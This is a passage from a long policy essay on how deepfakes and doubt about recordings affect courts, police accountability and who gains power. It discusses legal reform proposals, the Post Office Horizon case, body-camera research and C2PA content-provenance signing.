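Diamantis and colleagues think most proposed reforms rely on the false hope that fakes will always contain some flaw. They ask instead what courts should do about "deepest fakes", their name for fakes that are costless and undetectable. Legislators can't simply ban them, partly because the US Constitution's free speech protections cover much of what people do with the technology.

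Diamantis and colleagues propose letting the two sides test recordings as they already test witnesses, which they think would take only minor changes in procedure. Jurors would ask who made a video, how it reached the court, who benefits from it and what else supports it. Jurors would change more than the procedure, becoming better judges of recordings as they learned not to trust them automatically.

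The evidence rules assume people can distinguish genuine from synthetic media reasonably well, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The experiments on photographs and video found that most people can't. This defeats simpler arguments, but the argument by Diamantis and colleagues survives because it requires jurors only to judge the circumstances around a recording, not to spot a fake by looking at it.

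The argument is weaker where it treats courts' handling of lying witnesses as a success. People are barely better than chance at spotting lies, and juries can reach the wrong verdict even when both sides have lawyers and there is plenty of other evidence, as three juries did in Juan Rivera's case. If recordings become as open to dispute as testimony, the prejudices that affect testimony will affect them too.

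The proposal also depends on both sides being able to investigate. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, notes that authenticating a file may require the original device, platform records, laboratory work and an expert witness. Institutions can often afford these, but defence teams, victims and local journalists may not be able to. If fakes were perfect, some of this inequality would disappear, because no laboratory could help either side. But looking for witnesses and phone records would still cost money, as would a lawyer skilled in cross-examination.

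Most American criminal cases never reach a trial, where a jury could decide whether a recording is fake. The Supreme Court noted in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) that guilty pleas account for about 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. Suppose a prosecutor has a convincing fake and offers a man one year in prison if he pleads guilty, against ten years if a jury convicts him. Even if he is sure the jury has an 80% chance of recognizing the fake, a trial means an average of two years in prison, so he may well take the offer. These numbers are invented, but large gaps between offers and sentences are common. More people will risk a trial if courts get better at exposing fakes.

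Witnesses who could supply context may also be dead or missing. If the Iowa woman had died before the trial, a relative might have recognised her room and clothes, but a defence lawyer could have challenged how much the relative knew. When police kill someone and the only other witness is an officer, cross-examining that officer may be the only way to test the footage. Fakers also benefit when the person shown is dead, because that person cannot deny the words in a fabricated video. In *Mendones*, the judge became more suspicious when the claimants admitted that some witnesses were dead, but a witness's death is not in itself evidence of fraud.

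Diamantis and colleagues are probably right that courts won't collapse, because judges and juries have always had to work with evidence that might be false. But their proposal works best for a well-funded party in a case that goes to trial with living witnesses, and most people who accuse an institution, or are accused by one, lack at least one of these.

### Should the judge decide instead?

In *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023), Delfino argues that judges, not juries, should decide whether a disputed recording is genuine. Judges would also instruct jurors on how to use the recording and limit lawyers' attempts to exploit the existence of deepfakes. Delfino sees three problems: proving whether a recording is real, answering false claims that it is fake, and jurors' growing distrust of all recordings. The last two are her main reasons for giving the decision to judges, since a lawyer who can't prove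 that a video is fake can still make jurors doubt it.

This would help the bruised man if a judge found his friend's video genuine, because the officer's lawyer could not then invite jurors to dismiss it by suggesting that AI made it. If the judge rejected the video, the man could at least appeal the ruling, whereas nobody can correct jurors for distrusting the friend because they give no reasons.

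However, the judge would now have to decide whether the friend is credible, instead of whether a juror could believe her. Judges have a record of deferring to police officers, as the New York "dropsy" cases show, and some research suggests that they defer more than jurors do. Delfino's proposal would therefore reduce the liar's dividend in front of juries but give more power to judges, who on that evidence are more likely to trust officials. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and it probably depends on the local judges and juries.

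Under Delfino's limits on lawyers, a criminal defendant could not ask the jury to reject a police recording that a judge had wrongly ruled genuine. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement for confessions in *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986), holding that a defendant could still tell the jury how a confession was obtained after a judge had ruled it voluntary. Courts might therefore allow Delfino's limits in civil cases but not against criminal defendants.

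In cases without a jury, the judge who rules that a recording is fake has already seen it. Law Times reports that one Ontario judge, citing academic research, said a fake influences people even after they learn it is fake. The judge suggested that perhaps someone other than the trial judge should decide whether a recording is fake. That would be an improvement, but it would require a second judge and a separate hearing, which busy courts can seldom spare for a minor assault or a custody dispute.

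### Recordings at the International Criminal Court

The ICC has no juries and generally lets parties submit evidence freely, and its judges assess that evidence at the end of the trial. McDermott and colleagues point out that outsiders may therefore learn little about how the judges regard a video until the final judgment, which may discuss it only briefly.

Some of the 12 judges interviewed valued phone recordings as a way to rely less on testimony. Five praised recordings for showing the crime as it happened, and four thought recordings could replace live witnesses. One of them stressed how hard it is to persuade witnesses to come, bring them to The Hague and perhaps relocate them afterwards, and called using recordings "cheaper" and "more expeditious". Another compared a recording to a witness whose memory is "the memory of a chip in a smartphone". These judges were moving from testimony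 towards recordings, the opposite of the predicted shift, although they also wanted to know who had made the recordings.

Few ICC cases have tested this confidence. In 2017 judges issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Al-Werfalli that relied heavily on online videos apparently showing his part in unlawful killings, but he died before he could appear in court. In the case against Al Mahdi, prosecutors had video of the destruction of cultural property in Mali, but he pleaded guilty, so nobody challenged the video at trial. In a 2024 judgment in another Mali case, judges put considerable emphasis on independent support for journalists' videos.

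Dashti proposes a procedure for the first serious deepfake claim at the International Criminal Court (ICC). The party presenting a recording would give a basic account of its origin and authenticity. An objector would have to identify a concrete problem with the recording, but not prove it was fake, and the judges would then examine it as closely as the problem deserved. The ICC's founding treaty forbids judges to make an accused person disprove the case against them, so Dashti keeps the threshold for objecting low enough for a poorly funded defence to meet.

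Dashti also warns the court against demanding a perfect history for every file. Messaging apps remove data about when and where someone recorded a video, and platforms delete footage of atrocities before investigators can save it. Witnesses in a war usually film on ordinary phones, so a strict test would exclude much of the genuine evidence against armies and governments.

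## Who would gain and who would lose?

Doubt about recordings can help weak people as well as strong ones. A strict test for phone videos of a war would mostly protect the army that witnesses had filmed. In an ordinary criminal trial, the person on film is usually the defendant, so an equally strict test would protect him from the state.

In general, doubt about a genuine recording helps the person whom the recording contradicts. It helps more if the other side has the burden of proof, and more again if the person on film has records of his own to offer instead. Applied to six kinds of dispute, this gives a mixed picture:

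| Dispute | Whom a genuine recording usually hurts | Records the stronger side keeps | Likely effect of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen against police | Either, about equally often | Body-worn, car and cell cameras | Helps officers, because complainants have the burden of proof |
| State against defendant | The defendant | Police footage, forensic reports | Helps defendants whom footage incriminates, harms those whom it clears |
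| Abuse victim against abuser | The abuser | Usually none | Helps abusers, except where the abuser made the fake |
| Worker against employer | Whoever did not make it | Security cameras, door logs, accounts | Helps employers |
| Journalist against politician | The politician | Official photographs and archives | Helps politicians, mainly outside court |
| Investigator against army | The army | Drone footage, radio logs | Helps armies, more in public than in court |

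Most of these entries are judgements. Researchers have useful data on complaints against the police, on prosecutions and on politicians' denials, but hardly any on the rest.

### Defendants on police cameras

Body-worn cameras produce far more evidence against members of the public than against officers. For *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (2016), Merola, Lum and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 1,005 American state prosecutors' offices, and 321 replied. Where the police wore cameras, 92.6% of responding offices had used the footage to prosecute a private citizen and 8.3% to prosecute a police officer.

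Merola and colleagues point out that the gap between prosecutors' use of footage against citizens and against officers looks larger than it is, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than officers. The figures also count offices that had used footage at least once, not how often they used it. Still, if jurors came to doubt police footage, most of the weakened cases would be against civilians.

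Of the prosecutors who replied, 62.7% thought footage from the cameras would help the prosecution more than the defence, 58.3% expected more convictions and 62.3% expected more plea bargains. Many had been using footage for only a few months, so their answers are mostly expectations.

The state also has the heaviest burden of proof, which makes it vulnerable to doubt. Suppose the other evidence leaves a jury thinking there is a 50% chance that a man hit someone, and body-camera footage of the blow has a likelihood ratio of 50. The footage raises the probability of guilt to 98%. If doubt about deepfakes cuts the ratio to 10, the probability is only 91%, and a jury that requires 95% to convict will acquit. Weaker video evidence therefore helps defendants, though it hurts complainants who need video to meet their own burden of proof.

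The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the officer can still describe what the camera showed, and many jurors would believe her. But 66.9% of the prosecutors feared that jurors would come to expect footage and question an officer or witness whose account lacked it.

Other defendants need the footage. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) links a survey of 203 North Carolina prosecutors to the 505,787 cases they handled. Police forces in the state adopted cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, so the researchers could compare places with and without them. They estimate that cameras cut the rate at which Black people went to prison by 10.5%, about a quarter of its fall over a decade. Most of the reduction came from decisions made after arrest.

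Prosecutors had previously passed on the biases of the police, perhaps because they took subjective statements in police reports as fact or because they underestimated how biased the police were. Footage gave them something to check the reports against. This is perhaps the best evidence that people who decide cases rely on an officer's account when they have little else, and that recordings reduce that reliance.

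If prosecutors lost confidence in footage, they would have to rely on police reports again. That seems unlikely to happen on a large scale, since prosecutors have little reason to think that a police force faked a video that helps the defendant. Those who have learned from footage how unreliable some reports are might also remember that lesson. A defendant would be in more trouble if the helpful video came from his cousin's phone, because prosecutors would have more reason to suspect a fake.

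A study in one American jurisdiction, which the American Society of Criminology (2026) announced in July, found that body-camera evidence significantly changed case outcomes, but that the changes depended on the type of offence. The effects of doubt about recordings would presumably vary by offence too.

Overall, doubt about recordings would help defendants incriminated by genuine footage and harm those cleared by it. People in the first group are more often guilty, so a civil libertarian shouldn't welcome the change merely because some defendants gain from it.

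Officials can also turn one person's claim that a recording is fake into an accusation against someone else. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making deepfake videos of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, including one of a girl vaping. Specialists who looked at the vaping clip doubted that it was fake. Prosecutors later dropped the allegation, but news organisations around the world had already reported it.

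### People with only one recording

Abuse usually happens in private, so a victim's recording is probably the only one. If the accused is a former partner, he can often plausibly claim that she faked it, because she has hours of his voice and hundreds of pictures of him, and in a custody dispute she has a motive. Claims of fakery, even false ones, are therefore easier to believe between people who once lived together than between strangers.

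But an abuser has the same material and may have his own motive. Ontario judges already worry about fake threatening messages in family cases, and a mother who did not send one benefits if the judge is ready to doubt it. Women shown in fabricated sexual images also gain, since people are more likely to accept that the images are fake.

These gains probably don't make up for the losses. An accuser normally has the burden of proof, and a woman reporting abuse often starts with the credibility deficit that Tuerkheimer describes. The Iowa woman in *State v. Amyda* overcame a similar deepfake claim, but she could point to her own bedroom and a tattoo. Many threats are made by phone, and a voice gives a victim much less to point to. Nobody has measured how often deepfake claims succeed in family courts, where judges decide many cases quickly and without publishing their reasons.

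A worker who secretly records a manager could also lose credibility. When a reporter recorded the Japanese official Junichi Fukuda, he had no good answer to the recording. A manager today could say that the worker had cloned his voice. The employer, meanwhile, has security cameras, door logs, payroll data and staff who can testify that these systems work, and it chooses which records to search.

A tribunal will usually find it hard to believe that a company faked evidence against a worker, because faking it would take several employees and leave traces. Honest error in the company's systems is more likely, but courts have been slow to consider that too.

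### When courts trusted the institution's computer

One of the most damaging modern examples involved computer records rather than video. Britain's state-owned Post Office relies on sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run local branches, often inside a shop. From the late 1990s, the Post Office ran their accounts through a computer system called Horizon, which began to show money missing from branches. It treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting and took sub-postmasters to court.

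English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, it does not take much to displace the presumption, and that whoever relies on the computer must then prove it was reliable. But a sub-postmaster on trial, whose screen showed that she owed money, first needed some evidence of a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that supplied the system, held the error records.

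According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. In the previous 11 years they had convicted only 90, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The yearly rate rose more than sixfold. Anyone who saw the total might have asked why so many sub-postmasters were being convicted just after a new computer system arrived. But each court saw only one defendant, and only the organisation prosecuting them could see the pattern.

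Suppose, with invented figures, that in a given year one branch in 200 has a shortfall because the sub-postmaster stole money, and one in 200 has a false shortfall caused by a software error. A shortfall alone should then lead a jury to put the probability of theft at 50%. A jury that applies the presumption that the computer is right will rule out software error and treat every shortfall as theft.

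In December 2019, ruling on a claim brought by sub-postmasters, the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors in the Post Office's Horizon system could have caused shortfalls in their accounts, according to Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. Parliament quashed sub-postmasters' convictions in May 2024. Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending the system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

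In June 2026 the Post Office was still opposing an appeal against a conviction based on Capture, an older accounting program for its branches, as Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*. Beamish said that the convicted woman had died and that her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

The comparison with deepfakes has limits. Horizon did not record anyone taking money, and nobody in those cases had to choose between a doubted video and a witness. The sub-postmasters' lack of status may have mattered less than the presumption, since many were respected in their villages. But the scandal is strong evidence that courts can go on for years preferring an institution's records to the sworn word of hundreds of people. If fact-finders come to doubt files from strangers' phones but still trust official systems, disputes over what happened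 could go the same way.

### The English presumption today

Until 2000, English prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use a document it had produced. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing that requirement in 1997. Parliament did so, and the law has barely changed since.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. Courts would have accepted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the criminal courts' procedural rules. In the same debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Lord Arbuthnot said the minister had told him that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that digital evidence is reliable. He added that criminal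 courts in those countries had not ground to a halt.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules, discussed a draft on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. That concern is reasonable, because almost every prosecution now includes phone records, emails or a breath test. The committee approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate, but did not include it in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made at the end of June.

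Even a broader reform might not cover police cameras. When the Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption, it wanted any change to cover only evidence that software generates, not material that a device merely captures or records, according to the EWI, a body for expert witnesses. That distinction is getting harder to draw because many cameras now use software to sharpen faces or fill in detail.

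A bystander, like an institution, could rely on the presumption that computers are reliable to show that her phone was working. But that would not answer the usual objection to a bystander's video, which is that somebody made it up. The presumption was more useful to the Post Office, because nearly all it needed to establish was that its accounting system worked. Baroness Kidron warned in the Lords debate that the presumption is untrue in an age of deepfakes and "creates distrust in the law".

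### Officials who dispute recordings, and officials who alter them

Politicians have more ways than most people to exploit doubt, because they can deny a recording to millions without going to court. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception*, names Myanmar, Gabon, India and Spain as places where governments or politicians have contested damaging recordings. Spain is the plainest example. After police used force against voters in Catalonia's banned 2017 independence referendum, the foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said many of the pictures were fake. Some did come from other events, but others were genuine, and he could use the false ones to cast doubt on them all.

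In the best-known cases from Gabon and Myanmar, people doubted the government's own video. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view for months. When a video of him came out, some opponents called it machine-generated and suspected he was dead. He later reappeared, and the video was probably genuine, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

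Soon after Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, it broadcast a video of a detained politician saying he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the elected leader it had overthrown. Many viewers thought the video was a deepfake because of the strange voice and lip movements. Specialists thought it was more likely a poor recording of a real statement, which he may have made under duress. The viewers' mistake was understandable, but it drew attention away from the more likely abuse, coercion, which no analysis of the file could reveal.

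President Trump has described how he might use the liar's dividend himself. In September 2025 reporters asked him about a video that showed someone throwing a bag out of an upstairs window of the White House. His staff had already told the press that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump said the video was probably AI, and added that if something really bad happened he might have to blame AI. The incident was trivial and the remark may have been a joke, but he dismissed a genuine video that his own office had explained and faced almost no consequences.

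In January 2026 the White House altered a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents in Minnesota had arrested over a protest that interrupted a church service. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, first posted the photograph, in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The White House then posted a version in which she was crying. When journalists asked about it, the White House referred them to an official's post saying that the memes would continue.

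Journalists exposed the alteration easily because Noem had already published the original. If the White House had held the only copy, Levy Armstrong could have said that she had not cried, and people would have had to choose between her word and an official photograph. The incident happened between the two fatal shootings by federal agents in Minneapolis, when the government was also asking the public to believe its account of those deaths.

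Some doubt about recordings of politicians is deserved. In 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the Chechen leader accused of persecuting gay men, and remarked that everyone would know it was fake but that his reputation would suffer anyway. Readers may have little sympathy for Kadyrov, but honest politicians face the same threat. They can protect themselves by calling such a video fake, but that denial works as well for a politician whom a journalist has really caught.

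Denying that a recording is real helps politicians less in court than with the public, and less with people who have seen the video than with those who have only read about it. But many people learn about scandals by reading about them.

### Armies on film

Investigators of war crimes rely heavily on recordings because many witnesses are dead, missing or afraid. Dashti describes how people implicated by recordings might dispute them. A commander could say that someone had cloned his voice to fake an unlawful order, a government could call footage of beaten prisoners a fabrication, and a militia leader could say that his enemies had planted the file. These examples are hypothetical, since the ICC has not yet had to rule on a serious deepfake claim.

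Dashti argues that claiming a recording is fake can help the accused even if the judges reject the claim. It can delay the case and force the other side into an expensive argument between experts. It also gives the accused something to tell the public at home, who may never read the judgment. An army that expects never to face trial needs only this last benefit, so doubt probably helps armies most in the many conflicts that no international court can reach.

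Armies also have their own footage, so a state that disputes a villager's video of an airstrike can publish some of the aircraft's film and withhold the rest. Investigators can respond with satellite images and phone records held by companies and other governments. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, set up after the assassination of a former prime minister, used call records extensively. Investigators who doubt one institution's records can therefore partly avoid relying on them by using another's, but villagers can't do this without help.

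But the accused is not always the powerful side, so Dashti would keep it fairly easy for defendants to object. Some doubt about recordings protects a low-ranking fighter in custody, who may face a prosecution office with analysts, investigators and the cooperation of several states.

### From doubt to concentrated power

Together, individual gains like these could make it harder to expose people in power, who may then act with less restraint. The organisations meant to check them may also have less evidence.

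Weaker deterrence is the first step in this account and has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured the loss of the regulating effect that Rini describes. Body-worn cameras have had inconsistent effects on officers' conduct, so doubt about the footage might not change it much. Senior politicians may be different, because Nixon's successors know that a single tape ended his presidency.

There is much better evidence that institutions control the recordings that fact-finders trust. Police forces decide when cameras run and who sees the footage. The Cato Institute's *Learning About Police Bias* notes that police in North Carolina routinely shared footage with prosecutors and defence lawyers but rarely with the public. Techdirt quotes George Mason University research which found that police did not systematically use footage to review officers' conduct, and that agencies had adopted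 cameras largely for training and to protect officers from groundless complaints. In the 2016 survey of prosecutors, nearly 60% of jurisdictions had no policy on how long to keep footage.

Control of the archive has previously mattered more than technical skill. Soviet retouchers removed officials from a photograph with Stalin as they fell from favour, until he stood alone. Rini says the last version is plainly more painting than photograph. It didn't need to fool an expert, because the state controlled what newspapers and books could print.

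Doubt about recordings could increase the value of official archives, since organisations can document a file's history more easily than bystanders can. Pfefferkorn notes that cameras which attach a secure record of a picture's origin are so expensive that probably only professionals use them. But official archives also fail. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, a software bug in the courts' system caused evidence to be lost or appear lost, and the problem was covered up.

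An institution that holds the trusted files can release the ones that help it. Vice President Vance promoted the federal agent's recording of Renée Good's death because he thought it supported the agent. There are many examples like this, but no good count of how often forces withhold footage because it is embarrassing.

Selective release should backfire, because a sensible public would learn to treat withheld footage as a bad sign. Suppose a police force releases footage in 90% of cases where it clears the officer and in 20% of cases where it does not. The force is then eight times as likely to withhold footage after misconduct (80% against 10%), so someone who initially thought misconduct 50% likely should be 89% sure of it when no footage is released.

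This inference is weaker when a police force rarely releases footage. If the force releases footage in only 30% of cases that clear the officer and 10% of those that don't, silence is just 1.3 times as likely after misconduct as when the officer is cleared, which raises the same person's estimate of misconduct to about 56%. A force that takes six months to answer any request therefore benefits more from selective release than one that is usually open. These figures are invented, but the New York police's slow responses show that general secrecy is realistic.

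Without independent recordings, journalists would have fewer ways to challenge an official account, and the public would have less reason to believe them when they did. This last step is mostly conjecture. Courts have kept admitting videos from ordinary people, and the German newspaper's readers became more loyal after learning how easily fakes could fool them. The danger is probably greatest where the government already pressures judges and reporters. Pfefferkorn, drawing on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, describes authoritarian governments that want to be the only judges of what is true. Doubt about recordings would help such a government, though it would hardly be the cause of its power.

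### What could limit the effect

Institutions can benefit only if people believe them, and many aren't believed. Confidence in the American police and federal government is low and divided by party. Prominent people also damage their own credibility by sharing fakes. In the summer of 2025, the television host Chris Cuomo reacted to a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that was labeled as AI-generated, and Senator Mike Lee shared a forged resignation letter from the head of the Federal Reserve. Doubt can also hurt a government that loses trust, as nearly happened to Bongo's.

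This is a good argument about public opinion but a weaker one about individual cases. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge an officer, or a tribunal comparing a company's logs with a cleaner's account, may trust the institution far more than voters do. The Post Office won convictions for years even though it wasn't especially popular.

The state also has reasons to defend recordings. Prosecutors use video constantly, and rules that made it easy to dismiss a bystander's phone video would endanger their own cases. In *Amyda*, the state of Iowa argued for accepting a file of unknown origin. This shared interest may be an underrated protection for ordinary people's recordings, though it would disappear if prosecutors got easier rules for police files alone.

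Cheap cameras in many hands also limit the shift. If doubt has cut the likelihood ratio of a bystander's video to 3, one video raises an even chance to 75%. Four videos from people who don't know one another combine to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, which is stronger than the one good video in the bruised man's case. The bystanders' videos from Minneapolis had this strength.

The multiplication works only if the videos are independent. One person with a good generator can now make four matching clips, so agreement between clips is weaker evidence than it used to be. Confidence that they are independent has to come from the people who posted them, for instance because they posted at once from separate accounts and can each say where they were standing. Viewers are then relying on testimony again, though from several ordinary witnesses.

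Having several cameras also helps only where there are many people. Nobody films an arrest on an empty road, a beating in a cell or a threat in a kitchen from several angles. Doubt about recordings would do the most harm in these places, and on the road and in the cell the only other camera usually belongs to the police.

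## What would protect people whose word carries little weight?

A person with the only recording of a beating or a threat needs a way to show that it is genuine that doesn't depend on her own credibility. Engineers, lawyers and investigators have proposed several remedies, but many are easier for a police force to use than for her.

### Signing a recording as the camera makes it

Engineers have put most of their effort into cameras that sign their own recordings. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time, the device and any use of AI, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can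 later check the signature with a matching public key, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the manifest. If they match, nobody has changed the picture since the camera signed it. Editing programs that support the standard add signed entries, so a viewer can see, for example, that someone cropped a picture.

A valid signature doesn't show that the event happened, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that trust in the content still depends on how much people trust the signer. In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon cancelled the certificates used to verify its cameras' signatures, but the usual checking tools didn't look for cancelled certificates and kept accepting the picture,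 according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

The details in a manifest can be wrong even when the picture is genuine. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) replaced time stamps without detection and gave a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone a false location. An officer might dispute exactly these details. The researchers also found that an image from an Arizona government pilot scheme passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was unchanged. Complaints against the police can easily take that long. The researchers advise against relying on the standard for legal evidence yet, and the coalition has so far adopted only some of their suggestions.

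Most signatures don't survive reposting, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). When The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social media platforms, all eight stripped the marker, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. An invisible watermark in the picture can lead viewers back to a stored copy of the manifest, and Young and colleagues think combining the watermark and manifest works best. From January 2027 California will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible, and from 2028 it will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing.

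### A police camera and a bystander's phone

| | Police body-worn camera | Bystander's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Some makers sign all video | Some recent phones sign photographs |
| The original file | On a managed system that records who opened it | On a phone that its owner may lose or the police may seize |
| The copy the public sees | Released by the force, which can compare it with the original | Usually reposted, without its signature |
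| Who explains it in court | Trained staff | The person who filmed, if she dares |

Police equipment has had a head start in protecting and authenticating footage. The Star's *Axon boosts encryption, weighs blockchain to tackle body-cam ‘deepfakes’* (2019) reports that Axon, the leading maker of American police cameras, was already shipping a model that locked footage against playback or editing by default. Axis Communications' *Signed video for body worn cameras ensures authenticity of video evidence* describes a system that lets people trace a video to the individual camera.

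In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs a photograph's data at the sensor. Apple then develops and signs the picture on its servers, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory (2026) welcomes the idea in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He runs WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights. WITNESS began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, after people had dismissed genuine footage from places such as Syria as fake.

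The best argument for signing is that a phone signs a schoolgirl's picture the same way it signs a police chief's. A fact-finder still has to ask whether Apple's system works, but can ask less about the girl. Young and colleagues also think phones are easier to secure than personal computers, because a phone can usually detect whether its owner has tampered with the system. But Darnella Frazier shot video on the phone she happened to have and posted it on Facebook. Even today, she would probably need a newer phone and a different way to publish to benefit from signing.

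Free apps help people who can install them beforehand, such as a lawyer documenting injuries, but a passer-by will rarely have one installed. The International Bar Association's eyeWitness to Atrocities app records the time and place of a picture, computes its hash and stores a copy securely, and users can stay anonymous. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo accepted photographs taken with the app in a trial that ended with two militia commanders convicted.

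WITNESS (2025) worries that courts could dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks a signature. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media. Wider signing would push towards two tiers because a missing signature would become stronger evidence that a video is fake. Suppose 5% of genuine bystander videos reach viewers with a valid signature, and no fakes do. Someone who was 50% sure that a video was genuine should still be about 49% sure after learning that it is unsigned. If 90% of genuine videos arrive signed, they should be only 9% sure.

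So the more people use signing, the more it hurts those who can't. A careful judge would ask how often people like this witness have signed videos, but a judge whose own phone signs everything may not think to. If the answer is still 5%, the missing signature should barely count.

Privacy is the other main worry. The core standard doesn't require a name, and WITNESS wants to keep it that way, so that files record how they were made but not who made them. Its 2026 report sets out seven scenarios for misuse, including surveillance and the exposure of people's identities. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the report's warning that journalists and human rights defenders are among the most exposed. A witness against the police may have far more to lose from being identified than a police force does from identifying its cameras.

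*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes signatures that would show only that a photographer belongs to a group such as a news agency's network. Even the agency would not know which member took the picture. This would protect a freelancer in the network well, but it would not help Frazier, who belonged to none.

### Checking a recording against the world

Investigators can sometimes establish what a recording shows without knowing who made it. In July 2018, a video spread online of soldiers in Cameroon leading away two women and two small children and shooting them. The government called it fake. BBC Africa Eye investigated the video with help from Amnesty International and online volunteers, and explained its methods in *Anatomy of a Killing* (2018).

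The investigators matched the line of hills in the background to satellite data for Zelevet, a village near the Nigerian border. Buildings in the video appeared in satellite images from some dates and not others, which put the killings between late 2014 and early 2016. The shadows gave the sun's angle and narrowed the date to about two weeks in spring 2015. A minister had said that soldiers in that area wore different uniforms, but the team found photographs of troops there wearing the uniforms seen in the video. By the time the BBC published, the government had arrested seven soldiers, and in 2020 a military court sentenced four of them to ten years in prison.

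Nobody had to trust whoever filmed the killings. Anyone with a laptop could also repeat much of the work, although few people have the patience, and the BBC's name surely helped the findings spread.

Checks against public maps and photographs are becoming less useful, because a faker could now start from a real picture of the village, and the hills would match. The more likely a fake is to fail a check, the more useful the check is. Details that a faker would have to think of, such as which buildings stood in a particular month, are better. Records that other people hold are better still, since faking a recording does not create a hospital admission or put a phone near a mast.

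The same problem affects several videos of one event. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that signals which look independent can fail together, so agreement is informative only if people understand what the signals have in common. Suppose each of the four bystanders' videos had a 30% chance of appearing if there was a punch and a 10% chance if there wasn't, which gives the combined ratio of 81. If there was also a one-in-a-thousand chance that, without a punch, one person made all four, the combined ratio drops to about 7, and a fact-finder who began at 50% ends at 88% instead of 99%. More clips wouldn't help, because the same person could have made those too.

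Evidence that four different people were there helps. An investigator can check whether the accounts existed long before the event, ask each person for the original file, and interview them separately about what was happening outside the frame. Police recordings need the same checks. The two matching videos in the Ontario traffic stop came from one force, so their agreement was weak evidence against the claim that the force had altered them.

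Requiring deepfake detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran 200 genuine photographs and 200 AI images through five detection methods. At least one method wrongly flagged 28% of the genuine photographs, but two or more did so for only 2%. Requiring two to agree still caught 91.5% of the AI images. A court that adopted this rule would protect an honest litigant from an opponent who tries detectors until one gives the result he wants. The exact figures may not hold for other images, since all the fakes came from one generator and the genuine photographs were more than a decade old.

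Ali takes the idea partly from Scotland, where criminal courts require a second independent source for crucial facts. Critics there have long complained that the rule makes rape hard to prosecute. A woman with one doubted recording benefits if a court gives weight to corroboration, but she loses if the court requires it.

### Police footage in other hands

People depend on the police to say whether footage exists and is complete. A cheap safeguard would be for every police camera system to immediately send the hash of each new file to an outside body. That body would never see the video, but its records would show if the force later altered a file or denied having it. In New York, this would have exposed the cases in which police wrongly said there was no footage. It would not help when officers never switched their cameras on.

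Minnesota requires outside audits of police camera systems. In 2026 the Minnesota Security Consortium audited the Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, the state agency that investigated Floyd's death. The auditors depended on the agency for access to the system, and its commanders answered their questions. An audit like this can probably catch bad procedures more easily than deliberate concealment.

Outsiders can also keep their own copies of police records. In Starling Lab's *Narrative Watch*, researchers requested footage and reports from police departments across the country about incidents in which someone was seriously injured or killed, then hashed and stored what they received. Any later change to those files can be detected, but the archive holds only what the police chose or had to release.

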